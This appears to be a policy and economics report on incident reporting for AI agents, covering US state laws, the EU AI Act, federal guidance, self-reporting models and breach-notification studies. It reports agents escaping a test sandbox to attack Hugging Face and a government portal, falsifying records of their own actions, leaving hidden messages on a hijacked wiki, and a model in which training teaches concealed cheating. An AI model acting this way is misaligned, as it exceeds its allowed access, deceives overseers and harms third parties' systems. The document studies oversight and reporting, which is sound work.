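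In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that its model had filed visa applications on a live government website, the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must report any incident with their models at once and quickly repair the damage. Hoefer reports that the task force then put Emil Michael, an under secretary in the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to tell federal officials about breaches, hacks and other incidents. At the end of November, however, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report such escapes.

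The day after the task force's first formal meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance. By Hoefer's account, the guidance uses the term "super intelligence control incident" when an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do, and so undermines the rules or safeguards that its operator put in place to keep it within its task or under human supervision. An incident can meet this definition without affecting anyone outside the company. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

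These definitions match how agents fail more closely than anything in the state laws, because they depend on what the agent did to the limits placed on it rather than on how many people died. Besides notification, the guidance advises companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, look for root causes and strengthen controls before restarting a system. It also gives them channels for sharing information on incidents and near misses with the three agencies.

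The guidance excludes cases in which an adversary directed the agent. In a prompt injection, for example, someone hides instructions in a web page or email, and the agent follows them. Hoefer considers this a careful distinction because an agent that was tricked has a different fault from one that crossed a limit unprompted. But suppose the budgeting app's agent empties a customer's account after reading her email. On the first day, the company may not know whether a hidden instruction caused it. If the duty to report depended on the cause, the company would have a reason to delay reporting until it knew.

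The guidance also concerns the training and evaluation of advanced agents, so it applies to the test incidents of 2026 but not to the budgeting app, which customers already use. The task force's remit is broader and includes breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, in which a user writes prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

### Three incidents against the thresholds

The table applies the definitions to three incidents from 2026. The results for New York, Illinois and the federal guidance are hypothetical, since none of these rules were in force at the time.

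| Incident | State laws | AI Act definition | EU code of practice | Federal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | No, according to California officials, though the deception clause is arguable | Disputed | Probably, as a cyberattack | Yes |
| Medicare statistics portal | No | Probably not | Possibly, as a cybersecurity breach | Probably |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | No | No | No | Doubtful |

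In the Hugging Face break-in, agents evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, features that worried California's legislators. But the attack killed and injured nobody, and nothing published suggests damage near $1 billion. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later told the site that SB 53 is not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

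SB 53's deception clause is harder to rule out. The statute excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill. If agents falsified records to mislead OpenAI during that test, the exclusion would not obviously apply. The common explanation that SB 53 excludes safety tests is therefore too broad. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, for instance, states that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

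METR, the outside investigator, found agents falsifying records of their own actions, but it published this on 26 August, 16 days after Snow spoke. The falsifications were also small and easy to spot, so officials could still conclude that they did not show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The stronger conclusion is that the deception clause depends on details that only the developer has at first, so nobody outside OpenAI could have known in July whether it applied.

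The intrusion into Australia's Medicare statistics portal is a clearer case. It caused no injury or large loss, so the state laws would not require a report. The AI Act probably would not either, even if it covers intrusions in Australia. The intrusion looks like a control incident under the federal guidance, because OpenAI had asked the agent to research medicine spending and the agent broke into a government system to do it.

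The false murder tip did little harm and falls below nearly every reporting threshold. The state duties may not apply to the model involved, Claude Haiku 4.5, because it belongs to Anthropic's line of smaller models and may have needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. SB 53 encourages reports about such models but does not require them. The federal definition also fits poorly, because Anthropic had not forbidden the model to send forms, so it is hard to name a control that the model compromised. Yet the Philadelphia police thought the matter serious enough to complain publicly about the delay.

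### Did OpenAI owe Europe a report?

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened its inquiry after judging OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in insufficient. If OpenAI had no duty to report, it is less clear what standard the report failed to meet.

Fischer and Presta give the arguments against a duty to report the attack. It did not kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property, so it arguably fell outside the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission's guidelines list cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but they are not binding. The Act also exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and one of the models in the attack was unreleased.

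Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable, but warn that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta link to this article to support their doubt, although its summary contradicts them on this case. The text of the Act gives some support to the argument for a duty to report. The definition covers harm that an incident causes "indirectly", and it does not exclude damage to computer systems from harm to property. The exemption for testing is also weaker here than for a purely internal experiment, because GPT-5.6 Sol took part alongside the unreleased model and the agents reached another company's live systems.

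The code of practice gives the AI Office another reason to expect a report, because OpenAI had promised to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI linked its model to the breach on 19 or 20 July, so the deadline would be about 25 July. A promise in a voluntary code cannot widen the Act's definition, but OpenAI's promise makes it awkward for the company to argue that the definition was never meant to cover cyberattacks.

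The inquiry may settle what Article 55 covers. Until it does, a developer's lawyer could reasonably advise either reporting a similar attack or staying silent, which is cheaper.

### What the rules leave out

The most serious omission for deployed agents is that the state laws put the reporting duty on whoever trained the model, not on the company that deploys the agent. If the budgeting app runs on a licensed model, the app company has no duty to report anything, even though it holds the agent's log. The model's developer must report incidents involving its models, including those in customers' products, but only once it discovers them, and it would be unlikely to discover the care-home case.

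The AI Act does better here on paper, because it requires a business that uses a high-risk system to tell the provider and the authorities when it identifies a serious incident. But the Digital Omnibus postponed this duty along with other high-risk rules, and an app that cancels subscriptions is unlikely to count as high-risk anyway.

The state laws impose no duty on developers whose models fall below the computing threshold, although the legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that it may then need to act. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require every developer above the threshold to report critical safety incidents, but the penalty for failing to report does not apply to those with less than $500 million in revenue.

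The mandatory rules also leave out most near misses. Apart from the deception clause, the state definitions cover only injuries and catastrophes, and the AI Act requires a report only after serious harm. The federal guidance includes near misses but is voluntary. Companies can therefore choose whether to report the events they actually have, because mandatory reporting is limited to events that have hardly happened yet.

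None of the rules requires an independent investigation of an incident. California's emergency office must review the reports that developers file and may review those from the public, but SB 53 gives it no team to send into a company. Illinois comes closest, because from 2028 it will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor will check whether the company follows its own published safety framework, which must cover how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. Such an audit could reveal that a company never reads its logs, but it would not establish why a particular agent broke into a particular server.

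GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, finds the same gap in Europe, where the rules do not require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry.

Even if every company obeyed the American state laws, developers would learn slowly from each other's incidents. The states' prescribed form has four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Companies are not asked for the model's version, its instructions, the logs or the cause, which another developer would need to test its own agent. Officials then combine the reports into a yearly summary, without names, for legislators and the governor. An incident in Illinois in January 2027 might first appear in such a summary two years later. If only one or two companies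 report in a year, officials may have to remove nearly all the useful detail to keep them anonymous.

Both OpenAI and California's government now want stronger rules. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state in August to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends broader incident reporting, among other changes, but these recommendations would need to become law.

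### Secrecy without immunity

All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests, which journalists and rivals could otherwise use to obtain them. Officials can still share the reports. In California, they may send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. CalMatters (2025), a nonprofit newsroom, notes that even legislators may receive versions with trade secrets redacted.

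This protects a company from embarrassment more than from liability. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both state that they do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law. The RAISE Act also bars private lawsuits over violations of the Act itself, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes a similar limit in Illinois. So a customer could not sue merely because a developer missed the 72-hour deadline. She could still sue over the harm, and nothing in the reporting sections stops a court from ordering the company to hand over its report or the logs behind it.

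The recipients also have closer ties to law enforcement than NASA has in the American aviation scheme. In Illinois, the report goes directly to the attorney general. New York's office must consider sending reports to the attorney general, who can seek penalties under the RAISE Act. None of the three laws offers a safe harbour to a developer that reports early and honestly, although SB 53 prohibits employers from retaliating against certain employees who disclose serious dangers.

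European rules also give companies little protection when they report incidents. Under the Commission's reporting template, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. This helps a little, but a report can still contain damaging facts. The law firm Latham & Watkins warns that companies may face civil claims from affected users in addition to fines.

A company can still be sued over an incident that SB 53 did not require it to report. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and on 16 November 2026 the state sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). The state had found the same attack too minor to require a report. Both positions can be legally correct because the suit does not depend on SB 53's definition of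 an incident.

The case does not prove that disclosure causes lawsuits. Hugging Face had announced the breach before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, so the state would probably have heard of it whatever OpenAI did. But OpenAI's public technical report lists the dates when its staff saw warning signs and let testing continue. SB 53's secrecy covers only reports that a developer files under the law, so it does not protect a detailed account that a company publishes voluntarily. Hoefer observes that a candid report is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident, and companies will have noticed this too.

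### Counts and compliance

The legal texts show what companies must do, but not whether companies comply or whether reporting makes agents safer. Evidence on compliance is scarce. According to Mission Local, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

No official count of incident reports is available yet. California has a portal through which developers and members of the public can report incidents confidentially, but the Cal OES page that links to it, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, doesn't give the number of reports received. The state's first yearly summary is not due until 2027.

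That summary may not reveal much. If no agent incident so far has clearly met the threshold, developers could have filed nothing whether they complied with the law or ignored it. The summary could help distinguish these cases only if it also showed what California received through other routes. Every three months, large developers must send the emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, and some of the test incidents might appear there. But those quarterly summaries are secret too, and SB 53 does not require the office to publish how many it receives.

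## Theory: when a company gains from reporting

Companies decide for themselves whether to report most AI agent incidents, because current laws cover few of them. Economists have modelled similar decisions since the 1990s, mostly for polluters and hacked companies. Most of these models compare what a company expects to lose by reporting with what it expects to lose by keeping quiet.

### The reporting condition

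Call the cost of reporting C, the chance that the incident surfaces anyway p, and the cost to the company if it surfaces after a cover-up F. A company that cares only about money reports when

C < p × F

Suppose the budgeting app's agent has cancelled payments for several thousand customers, and the company has found out. Reporting the incident would cost it $10 million in fines, lawsuits and lost customers. If it hides the incident, there is a 20% chance that a bank or a journalist works out what happened, which would cost it $30 million. Hiding the incident therefore costs $6 million on average (0.2 × 30), less than reporting it, so the company keeps quiet.

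Raising p to 0.5 would reverse the choice, because silence would then cost $15 million. Cutting C to $5 million would also reverse it. The table shows how much each policy would have to change its part of the condition if used alone.

| Policy | Effect | Change needed before the company reports |
|---|---|---|
| Audits, whistleblower protection | Raise p | From 0.2 to more than 0.33 |
| Penalties for hiding an incident | Raise F | From $30 million to more than $50 million |
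| Safe harbour, confidential reporting | Lower C | From $10 million to less than $6 million |

A penalty encourages reporting only if it falls on concealment. Suppose a legislature instead adds a $20 million fine for the harm itself, which the company pays whether it reports the harm or someone else exposes it. C rises to $30 million and F to $50 million, so silence costs $10 million on average. The fine increases the amount the company saves on average by staying silent from $4 million to $20 million.

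Some governments are trying to lower C. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes Indian guidelines for a national AI incident database in which reporting carries no threat of penalty. But regulators do not control every part of C. Pustozerova and colleagues note that companies may also underreport because they fear exposing intellectual property, and waiving penalties does not reduce that risk.

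The value of p can differ greatly between incidents at the same company. Once Hugging Face had announced its break-in, OpenAI had little chance of staying hidden. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) describes another case, in which OpenAI's agents took over a little-known German wiki to leave one another messages. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known for weeks before the press revealed it. They may have been waiting for an investigation to finish, but few people would have noticed if they had said nothing.

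### A lower penalty for those who report

Kaplow and Shavell (1994) showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* that a regulator can be lenient with companies that report harm without making it cheaper for them to cause harm.

Suppose fines are the only cost. A company that hides an incident faces a 20% chance of a $30 million fine, or $6 million on average. If the regulator sets the fine for companies that report at just under $6 million, the company reports because doing so is slightly cheaper. Deterrence stays almost the same, because the company still expects an incident to cost about $6 million when it decides how much to spend on safeguards. The regulator, meanwhile, no longer has to detect the companies that come forward. Reporting also replaces the risk of a $30 million fine with a smaller, certain one, which matters to a small firm that the larger fine would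 bankrupt.

The discount has to stop at about that point. If the regulator waived the whole fine, an incident would cost the company nothing and it would have less reason to prevent one. Guerrero and Innes found signs of this in data on industries in each American state from 1989 to 2003. State environmental laws that gave limited immunity to companies that audited themselves and reported violations tended to reduce toxic pollution, while sweeping immunity increased it. States chose their own laws, so other differences between them may explain part of the result.

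For AI companies the problem may be the reverse, because even waiving the entire fine can be too little. Suppose that $3 million of the app company's $10 million is a fine and the other $7 million is lawsuits and lost customers. If the regulator waives the fine, reporting still costs the company $7 million, compared with $6 million for silence. To make reporting worthwhile, the regulator would have to keep the report confidential, limit its use in court, or raise p.

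Companies have even less reason to report near misses. Nobody outside the company has been harmed, so p is close to zero, and a few hours of a lawyer's time can outweigh p × F. Larger penalties hardly help when discovery is so unlikely. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests giving companies that disclose near misses liability protection or "good faith" credits with regulators. A credit could make C negative, so that a company gains by reporting even when nobody would have found out.

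### Why a company may prefer not to look

Kaplow and Shavell assume that companies know what they have done, but AI developers often don't. Most of the agent incidents of 2026 went unnoticed in logs for weeks. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) studies companies that must investigate before they know whether they have broken the rules.

Their example is the Coors Brewing Company, which carried out a costly review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado. The company found that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol vapour and disclosed this. The state health department then sought more than $1 million in fines, although it would never have known about the violations without the review.

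The budgeting app company has the same problem before it finds the cancelled payments. If the incident surfaces while the company is unaware of it, nobody can allege a cover-up, so suppose the cost is only $15 million. The expected loss is 0.2 × 15 = $3 million. If the company searches its logs and finds the incident, it can report at a cost of $10 million or hide it at an expected cost of $6 million. Even hiding it costs $3 million more than the expected loss without a search. The company doesn't know in advance whether there is an incident to find, so it will weight that extra $3 million by the chance that there is one. It also has to pay for the search.

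The $6 million figure is a minimum, because searching can also raise p. Pfaff and Sanchirico focus on this effect, which arises because an investigation leaves behind documents that a regulator can seize and employees who might talk. If p rose to 0.3, hiding the incident would cost $9 million.

A duty to report what the company knows makes this worse if it raises F only for companies that knew. The regulator can fix this in two ways. It can protect reports so well that C falls to $3 million or less, so that finding the incident costs the company nothing extra. Or it can require companies to monitor their agents and punish those that don't. If an unaware company that had failed to monitor also faced a $30 million cost, its expected loss would be $6 million, and it would save nothing by not looking.

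In Pfaff and Sanchirico's ideal solution, companies that did not investigate pay higher fines, set so that the expected fine equals the harm whether or not a company investigated. But regulators can rarely observe how hard a company looked, so the article proposes three substitutes: how the violation came to light, whether the company disclosed it, and whether the company would have fixed it if it had known.

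Companies that investigate leave a paper trail, so how a violation came to light helps show whether the company investigated. In the article's example, the regulator catches 30% of the companies that investigated and 15% of those that didn't. It finds incriminating documents in 70% of the cases against companies that investigated and in 20% of the others. If the regulator fines companies 1⅓ times the harm when it finds such documents and eight times the harm when it doesn't, every company's expected fine equals the harm it caused. (The article gives the lower fine as one third of the harm, but the expected fines equal the harm only if it is 1⅓ times.) A legislature seems unlikely to adopt this, because a company with a damning internal file would pay a sixth of what a company with no file pays.

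Pfaff and Sanchirico's "inverse negligence", which punishes companies for missing faults they would have fixed, seems better suited to AI. For example, a test environment left open to the internet by mistake is easy to close once someone notices. A developer would pay extra if it never checked, and nothing if it checked and closed the environment. Monitoring may also be easier to verify at an AI developer than in a brewery, because software that scans an agent's logs can record each scan.

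In a 1995 policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduced fines for companies that disclosed their own violations. It waived the part of a fine that reflects the gravity of the violation if the company found the violation through systematic auditing, disclosed it within 10 days, corrected it within 60 days, took steps to prevent a repeat, and cooperated. Companies that found the violation some other way but met the other conditions got 75% off that part of the fine. Repeat violations and violations that risked serious harm did not qualify. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes similar safe harbours for AI companies.

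Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that a company can abuse such a discount by reporting minor violations to distract from serious ones. An AI developer could likewise report twenty agents that ignored a spending limit and leave out the one that stole a password. So the regulator still needs a way to find incidents on its own, even if every company appears to be reporting.

### When a duty to report works

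*The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) models a law that requires companies to report security breaches to an authority. The authority audits some companies at random, fines those with unreported breaches, and passes on what it learns so that other companies can protect themselves.

Reporting costs a company an amount the researchers call disclosure costs, which covers paperwork and possible damage to its reputation. A company that conceals a breach pays nothing extra unless an auditor finds it, in which case it pays the disclosure costs and a sanction. Companies report only if the probability of an audit is at least

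disclosure costs ÷ (disclosure costs + sanction)

The same reporting condition applies when only an audit can reveal a hidden breach. Disclosure costs the app company $10 million, and a $20 million sanction raises its total loss to $30 million if an audit finds the breach, so the minimum probability of detection that makes reporting worthwhile is one in three. Without audits, no sanction is large enough. This is consistent with the low compliance with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) mentions.

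The formula allows a rough comparison of the AI laws. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a developer that would lose $10 million by reporting gains from doing so only if the chance of discovery is at least 91% (10 ÷ 11). The law gives California's emergency office no team of auditors. The EU's maximum penalty is 3% of turnover, or about $300 million for a company with $10 billion in turnover. At the same $10 million reporting cost, that company would gain from reporting if the chance of discovery were just over 3%. The gap between the two laws is probably smaller than in this calculation, because actual fines may be far below the maximum and a developer caught hiding an incident would also lose customers and trust.

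Audits are expensive at the scale the formula requires. If disclosure costs and the sanction are equal, the authority must audit half of all companies. Laube and Böhme calculate that covering the 80,000 German companies with more than 50 employees would take 40,000 audits. AI regulation would be more manageable if it covered only a few large developers, but a duty on every business that deploys an agent would require a similar number of audits.

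A larger sanction would allow fewer audits. At a 5% audit rate, the app company would report if the sanction were $190 million. But an auditor who finds an unreported breach cannot tell whether the company hid it or never noticed it. Laube and Böhme assume that companies miss 20% of their breaches, so a very large sanction would also fall on honest companies with imperfect monitoring.

Punishing companies for not knowing about breaches at least gives them a reason to look. In *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (2015), a companion model, Laube and Böhme find that companies under a reporting duty spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them, although some enforcement practices can shift spending back towards prevention. In Pfaff and Sanchirico's model, by contrast, companies investigate too little. The results differ because Laube and Böhme assume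 that auditors find every breach, including those the company missed, while Pfaff and Sanchirico assume that the regulator is more likely to find a violation if the company has already investigated. The effect of a reporting duty on how much companies monitor their AI agents may therefore depend on whether officials can examine the logs themselves or must rely on what the company has found in them.

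Laube and Böhme find that even when companies obey a duty to report, it benefits society only if one company's breach endangers others, reporting costs little, companies detect most breaches, and the authority is good at spreading lessons. AI developers probably meet the first condition, since a single evaluator's faulty test led to intrusions by several companies' models. American state laws look weak on the last condition because the summaries they provide for are anonymised and yearly.

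### Who benefits from a report

If Google had promptly warned of Gemini's intrusions, that might have helped Anthropic avoid its own. The benefit would have gone to a competitor, and the condition C < p × F does not include it.

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models companies that agree to share what they know about attacks and defences. Each company can spend less on security because part of its partner's spending protects it too. In the model, sharing lowers each company's total expected costs. But if each company is free to choose how much to share, the only stable outcome is that nobody shares anything.

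Suppose two companies would each spend $10 million on security if they worked alone. They agree to share half of what they learn, so that every dollar one company spends is worth 50 cents to the other. In a simple version of the model, each now spends $6.7 million and is as safe as before, because it gets another $3.3 million worth of protection from its partner. But if company A stops sharing while B continues, B has to go back to spending $10 million. Half of that spending still benefits A, so A can cut its own to $5 million. Breaking the agreement saves A $1.7 million, but B then has no reason to keep sharing, and once B stops, both companies are back to spending $10 million.

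Gordon and colleagues' model assumes that a company gains nothing when a rival suffers a breach. But a real AI developer might win customers from a competitor whose agent had just deleted someone's database, which would give the developer another reason not to report.

One proposed remedy is to charge each member for the losses the others suffer and pay it a fixed subsidy in return. A company that withheld a useful warning would then pay for the damage. However, the organisation running the scheme would have to verify every member's losses, which is much of the information a reporting regime is meant to collect. A compulsory duty to report, backed by real audits, is cruder but needs less information.

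### Staff, visible agents and faults worth fixing

All these calculations depend on the assumption that a company is one rational actor that knows the penalties. The basic condition also depends on the assumption that the company gains nothing from fixing the fault.

Managers usually learn of an incident from an employee, whose interests may differ from the company's. Suppose a safe harbour has cut the app company's C to $5 million, so the company would gain by reporting. The engineer who finds the cancelled payments also wrote the faulty check, and she expects to lose her job if she mentions it. She stays silent, so the company never gets to decide whether to report. Angelucci and Han note that leniency schemes for companies often protect the employees involved too, but that schemes for employees who report are rare.

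Staff can also make concealment harder. If each person who knows about an incident has an independent 3% chance of telling an outsider, p is 26% when ten people know and 78% when fifty do. Whistleblower protection raises the 3%, and fear among employees lowers it. Surveys are a better guide than theory to how common that fear is.

Companies also have to guess at p and F. Lawyers still disagree about whether EU law required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, and a developer that thinks it has a good defence will expect a smaller penalty for not reporting. Users and other outsiders may instead be held back by limited technical knowledge, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, and neither immunity nor a fine would fix that.

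An agent that acts on other people's systems leaves evidence outside the company's control. When Replit's agent deleted a customer's database, the customer was watching, so p was effectively 1 and the company had nothing to gain from silence. But evidence of harm does not always identify the developer. Hugging Face did not know at first whose agents had broken in. Requiring agents to identify their operator to the websites they use would raise p without any audits.

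A company can gain more from fixing a fault than it risks by finding it. If the app company expects to save $5 million in future refunds by repairing its agent, it will search its logs even though knowing about the incident adds $3 million to its expected losses. It can then fix the agent without telling anyone. A company's own interest in safety may therefore lead it to look for incidents but not to report them.

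### Models of AI vendors and agents

Two formal models from 2026 deal with AI, though neither covers a company's decision to report an agent incident. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an AI vendor and a business that deploys its product. The vendor meets the visible requirements for documentation and then does only as much to prevent harm as the risk of enforcement justifies. The business could monitor the product, but evidence of a fault is of little use if the business cannot afford to switch vendors.

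In the worked example, a business with high switching costs hardly monitors at all, and the probability of harm is 0.37. Making it easier to switch roughly triples monitoring and reduces the probability to 0.27. Adding strong independent audits reduces it to zero. The numbers are illustrative, but they may help explain why the app company might leave its agent's logs unread even though it is best placed to read them.

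Burnat and Davidson treat incident reporting as another source of evidence for the regulator, one the vendor cannot block by making its product hard to audit. The effect of reporting on the vendor equals the sanction multiplied by the share of incidents that the reports effectively cover. A duty that leaves 90% of incidents unreported therefore has a tenth of the effect it would have if every incident were reported.

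Hochberg applies similar reasoning to the AI system itself. A developer that catches its AI system cheating on tasks may penalise each detected case in training, but undetected cheating still earns a reward. In Hochberg's model, when cheating is easy to hide and the system's estimated chance of doing the task honestly is low, training can replace open cheating with concealed cheating. The developer then sees fewer alerts and may sincerely report that it has solved the problem.

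Rewarding the system for admitting that it cannot do a task can counter this, and OpenAI announced such a reward after the July break-in. In Hochberg's simulations of a single neural network, the reward often failed if it was introduced together with the penalty, but worked in nearly all runs if it was present from the start of training. Nobody has yet tested whether the model's conditions hold for real language models. Hochberg recommends that developers report incidents to an independent body and state which fix they applied, whether it removed the cause or only penalised the behaviour, and whether a monitor not used in training confirmed that it worked.

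## Studies of changes in data breach notification law

Economic models don't settle whether a duty to disclose makes companies prevent more incidents or just look less hard for them. Data breach notification laws allow an empirical test because American states adopted them at different times. The laws probably reduced reported identity theft modestly, by about 5% in their early years, and perhaps by more where companies also had to tell a regulator. Researchers disagree about whether the laws reduced the number of breaches.

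### Fifty-one starting dates

California's data breach notification law took effect in July 2003. No other state had one until 2005, and Alabama and South Dakota did not pass theirs until 2018. Because the laws protected some Americans years before others, researchers can compare these groups as a natural experiment, even though nobody assigned the laws at random.

The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in states that adopted a law with the change over the same period in states without one. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2023) illustrates the method with two states. Colorado adopted a law in 2006, and identity theft reports there fell from 92.5 per 100,000 people that year to 89 in 2007. In New Mexico, which had no law yet, reports rose from 83 to 87.5. Colorado's rate fell by 3.5 and New Mexico's rose by 4.5, so the law's estimated effect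 is eight fewer reports per 100,000 people. This estimate is right only if Colorado's rate would have risen as much as New Mexico's without the law.

Vaaler and Greenwood (2023) note in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* that states with heavier use of electronic data and stronger consumer protection tended to pass these laws earlier. California's timing owed more to chance, according to Murciano-Goroff (2019) in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?* While the bill was before the legislature, hackers broke into a state data centre that held information about the legislators, and its managers did not tell the people affected for two months. The bill then passed with no votes against.

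Another difficulty is that the laws apply according to where the customer lives, not where the company is. From 2003 a retailer in Ohio had to notify its Californian customers of a breach, and any security it added would have protected its customers in Ohio too. A comparison between the two states would miss that benefit and understate the effect of California's law.

Legislators wanted notification laws to prompt customers to protect themselves and companies to invest in security. If only customers respond, identity theft should fall but breaches should not. If companies respond as well, both should fall.

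### Reported identity theft

*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 to estimate that adopting a disclosure law reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier version of the study found no significant effect, so the result may depend on the years or methods chosen.

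It is unclear how large a benefit the 6.1% fall represents. The FTC figures do not record how thieves obtained the data, and Kesari reads the result as a fall in all reported identity theft. Romanosky and colleagues cite a figure that company breaches caused at most 35% of known identity thefts. If all identity theft fell by 6.1%, the laws must have prevented at least one in six of the thefts that began with a breach, which would be a large effect for a notification letter. If only breach-related theft fell by 6.1%, total identity theft fell by about 2%.

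Vaaler and Greenwood repeated the analysis with FTC data for 2005 to 2010 and found a similar fall of about 5%. When they extended the period to 2019, the effect was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that the laws did little to reduce the misuse of data in the longer term, and note that identity thieves became more sophisticated during the 2010s.

The longer study does not show that the benefit disappeared, though. Its estimate is still a fall of about 3%. The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of effects compatible with the data) from an 8% fall to a 2% rise, which includes the earlier estimate of a 5% fall. Also, more than 40 of the 51 jurisdictions (the states and Washington, DC) had a law by the end of 2010, which left few without one for comparison in the later years.

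Complaints are an imperfect measure of theft. A letter about a breach may prompt people to check their accounts and report fraud they would otherwise have missed. If so, the laws increased the share of thefts reported to the FTC, and actual theft fell by more than complaints did.

### Telling a regulator as well

The laws differ in their requirements as well as their dates. Only some require a report to a regulator in addition to notice to the people affected. Kesari used FTC complaints from 2000 to 2020 to estimate the effect of each provision separately.

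The method, synthetic control, refines difference-in-differences. It compares Colorado with a weighted blend of several states rather than with New Mexico. The weights are chosen so that the blend's theft rate before the law changed closely matches Colorado's. Any gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect.

| Provision | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Companies must tell affected people | −5.6% |
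| Companies must tell a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Companies must tell credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Notice has a fixed deadline | −9.3% |
| Encrypted data counts if the thief also took the key | −11.5% |
| Victims can sue under the breach law | −3.4% |
| Low-risk breaches are not exempt | +4.9% |

Unlike most customers, regulators such as state attorneys general can investigate, ask a court to order better security, seek money for victims and fine companies that failed to notify. In 2018 a group of attorneys general reached a $148 million settlement with Uber over a breach. Customers often do nothing after learning of a breach. Surveys that Kesari cites found that between 9% and 30% of people take up identity protection services when a company offers them.

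Public notices can also fail to reach the public. Vaaler and Greenwood searched the online archives kept by 19 of the 51 jurisdictions for a 2021 breach at Volkswagen's and Audi's American businesses, which exposed data on more than three million people. Several archives had no entry for it. Indiana's gave only the date and the numbers affected, while North Dakota's included the letter to customers and an account of the incident from the company's lawyers. How well a customer could judge Volkswagen's handling of the breach therefore depended on which state's archive they read.

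The 9.6% figure for notifying regulators is still weaker evidence than it looks. Kesari's summary of results gives no confidence intervals, so it is unclear whether 9.6% differs reliably from 5.6%. Where a state introduced the duties to notify regulators and customers in a single law, the 9.6% also includes any effect of notifying customers. The effects of the provisions probably overlap in other ways too. If the six helpful provisions had separate effects, a state that adopted all six would reduce identity theft complaints by about 39%, which is hard to believe.

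The figure does not measure confidential reporting either, because every state that requires a report to a regulator also requires companies to tell the people affected. Six states also post the reports online. Alabama lets companies mark information as confidential, which exempts it from public-records requests, but they must still notify the affected customers.

### When companies must disclose low-risk breaches

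Most states don't require a company to notify people of a breach if it concludes that the breach is unlikely to harm anyone. Consumer advocates dislike this exemption because the company judges its own case, and so could explain away a serious breach. But Kesari found that identity theft reports rose by about 5% in states that made companies notify people even of low-risk breaches.

People who receive too many harmless warnings may stop reading them and miss the one that matters. Kesari gives more weight to the exemption's effect on companies. To qualify, a company usually has to investigate the breach, and in New Jersey it must write down its conclusion and keep the record for five years. A company equipped to investigate may have better security in general. The exemption also gives companies more reason to protect data in advance, because limiting the damage from a breach can spare them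 a public notice.

It is also possible that theft didn't rise and that more letters simply produced more complaints. Kesari doubts this because complaints did not rise after states passed their first notification laws. The argument is reasonable but not decisive, since a fall in theft could have outweighed a rise in the share of victims who complained.

By Kesari's account, an earlier study by Sullivan and Maniff (2016) found the opposite, with more identity theft in states that exempted low-risk breaches. Sullivan and Maniff used data up to 2015 to examine which provisions were associated with more or less theft, while Kesari compared states before and after a change in the law. Kesari's design is better suited to finding causes, but two studies with opposite results are weak evidence for a rule. Both found that identity theft was lower where companies had to tell regulators.

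### Did companies have fewer breaches?

A count of known breaches is as hard to interpret as a count of incident reports. A disclosure law may make companies more careful, but it also changes the share of breaches that outsiders hear about. If a law cut breaches by a fifth but raised the share that became known from 40% to 50%, the count would stay the same and the law would appear to have had no effect.

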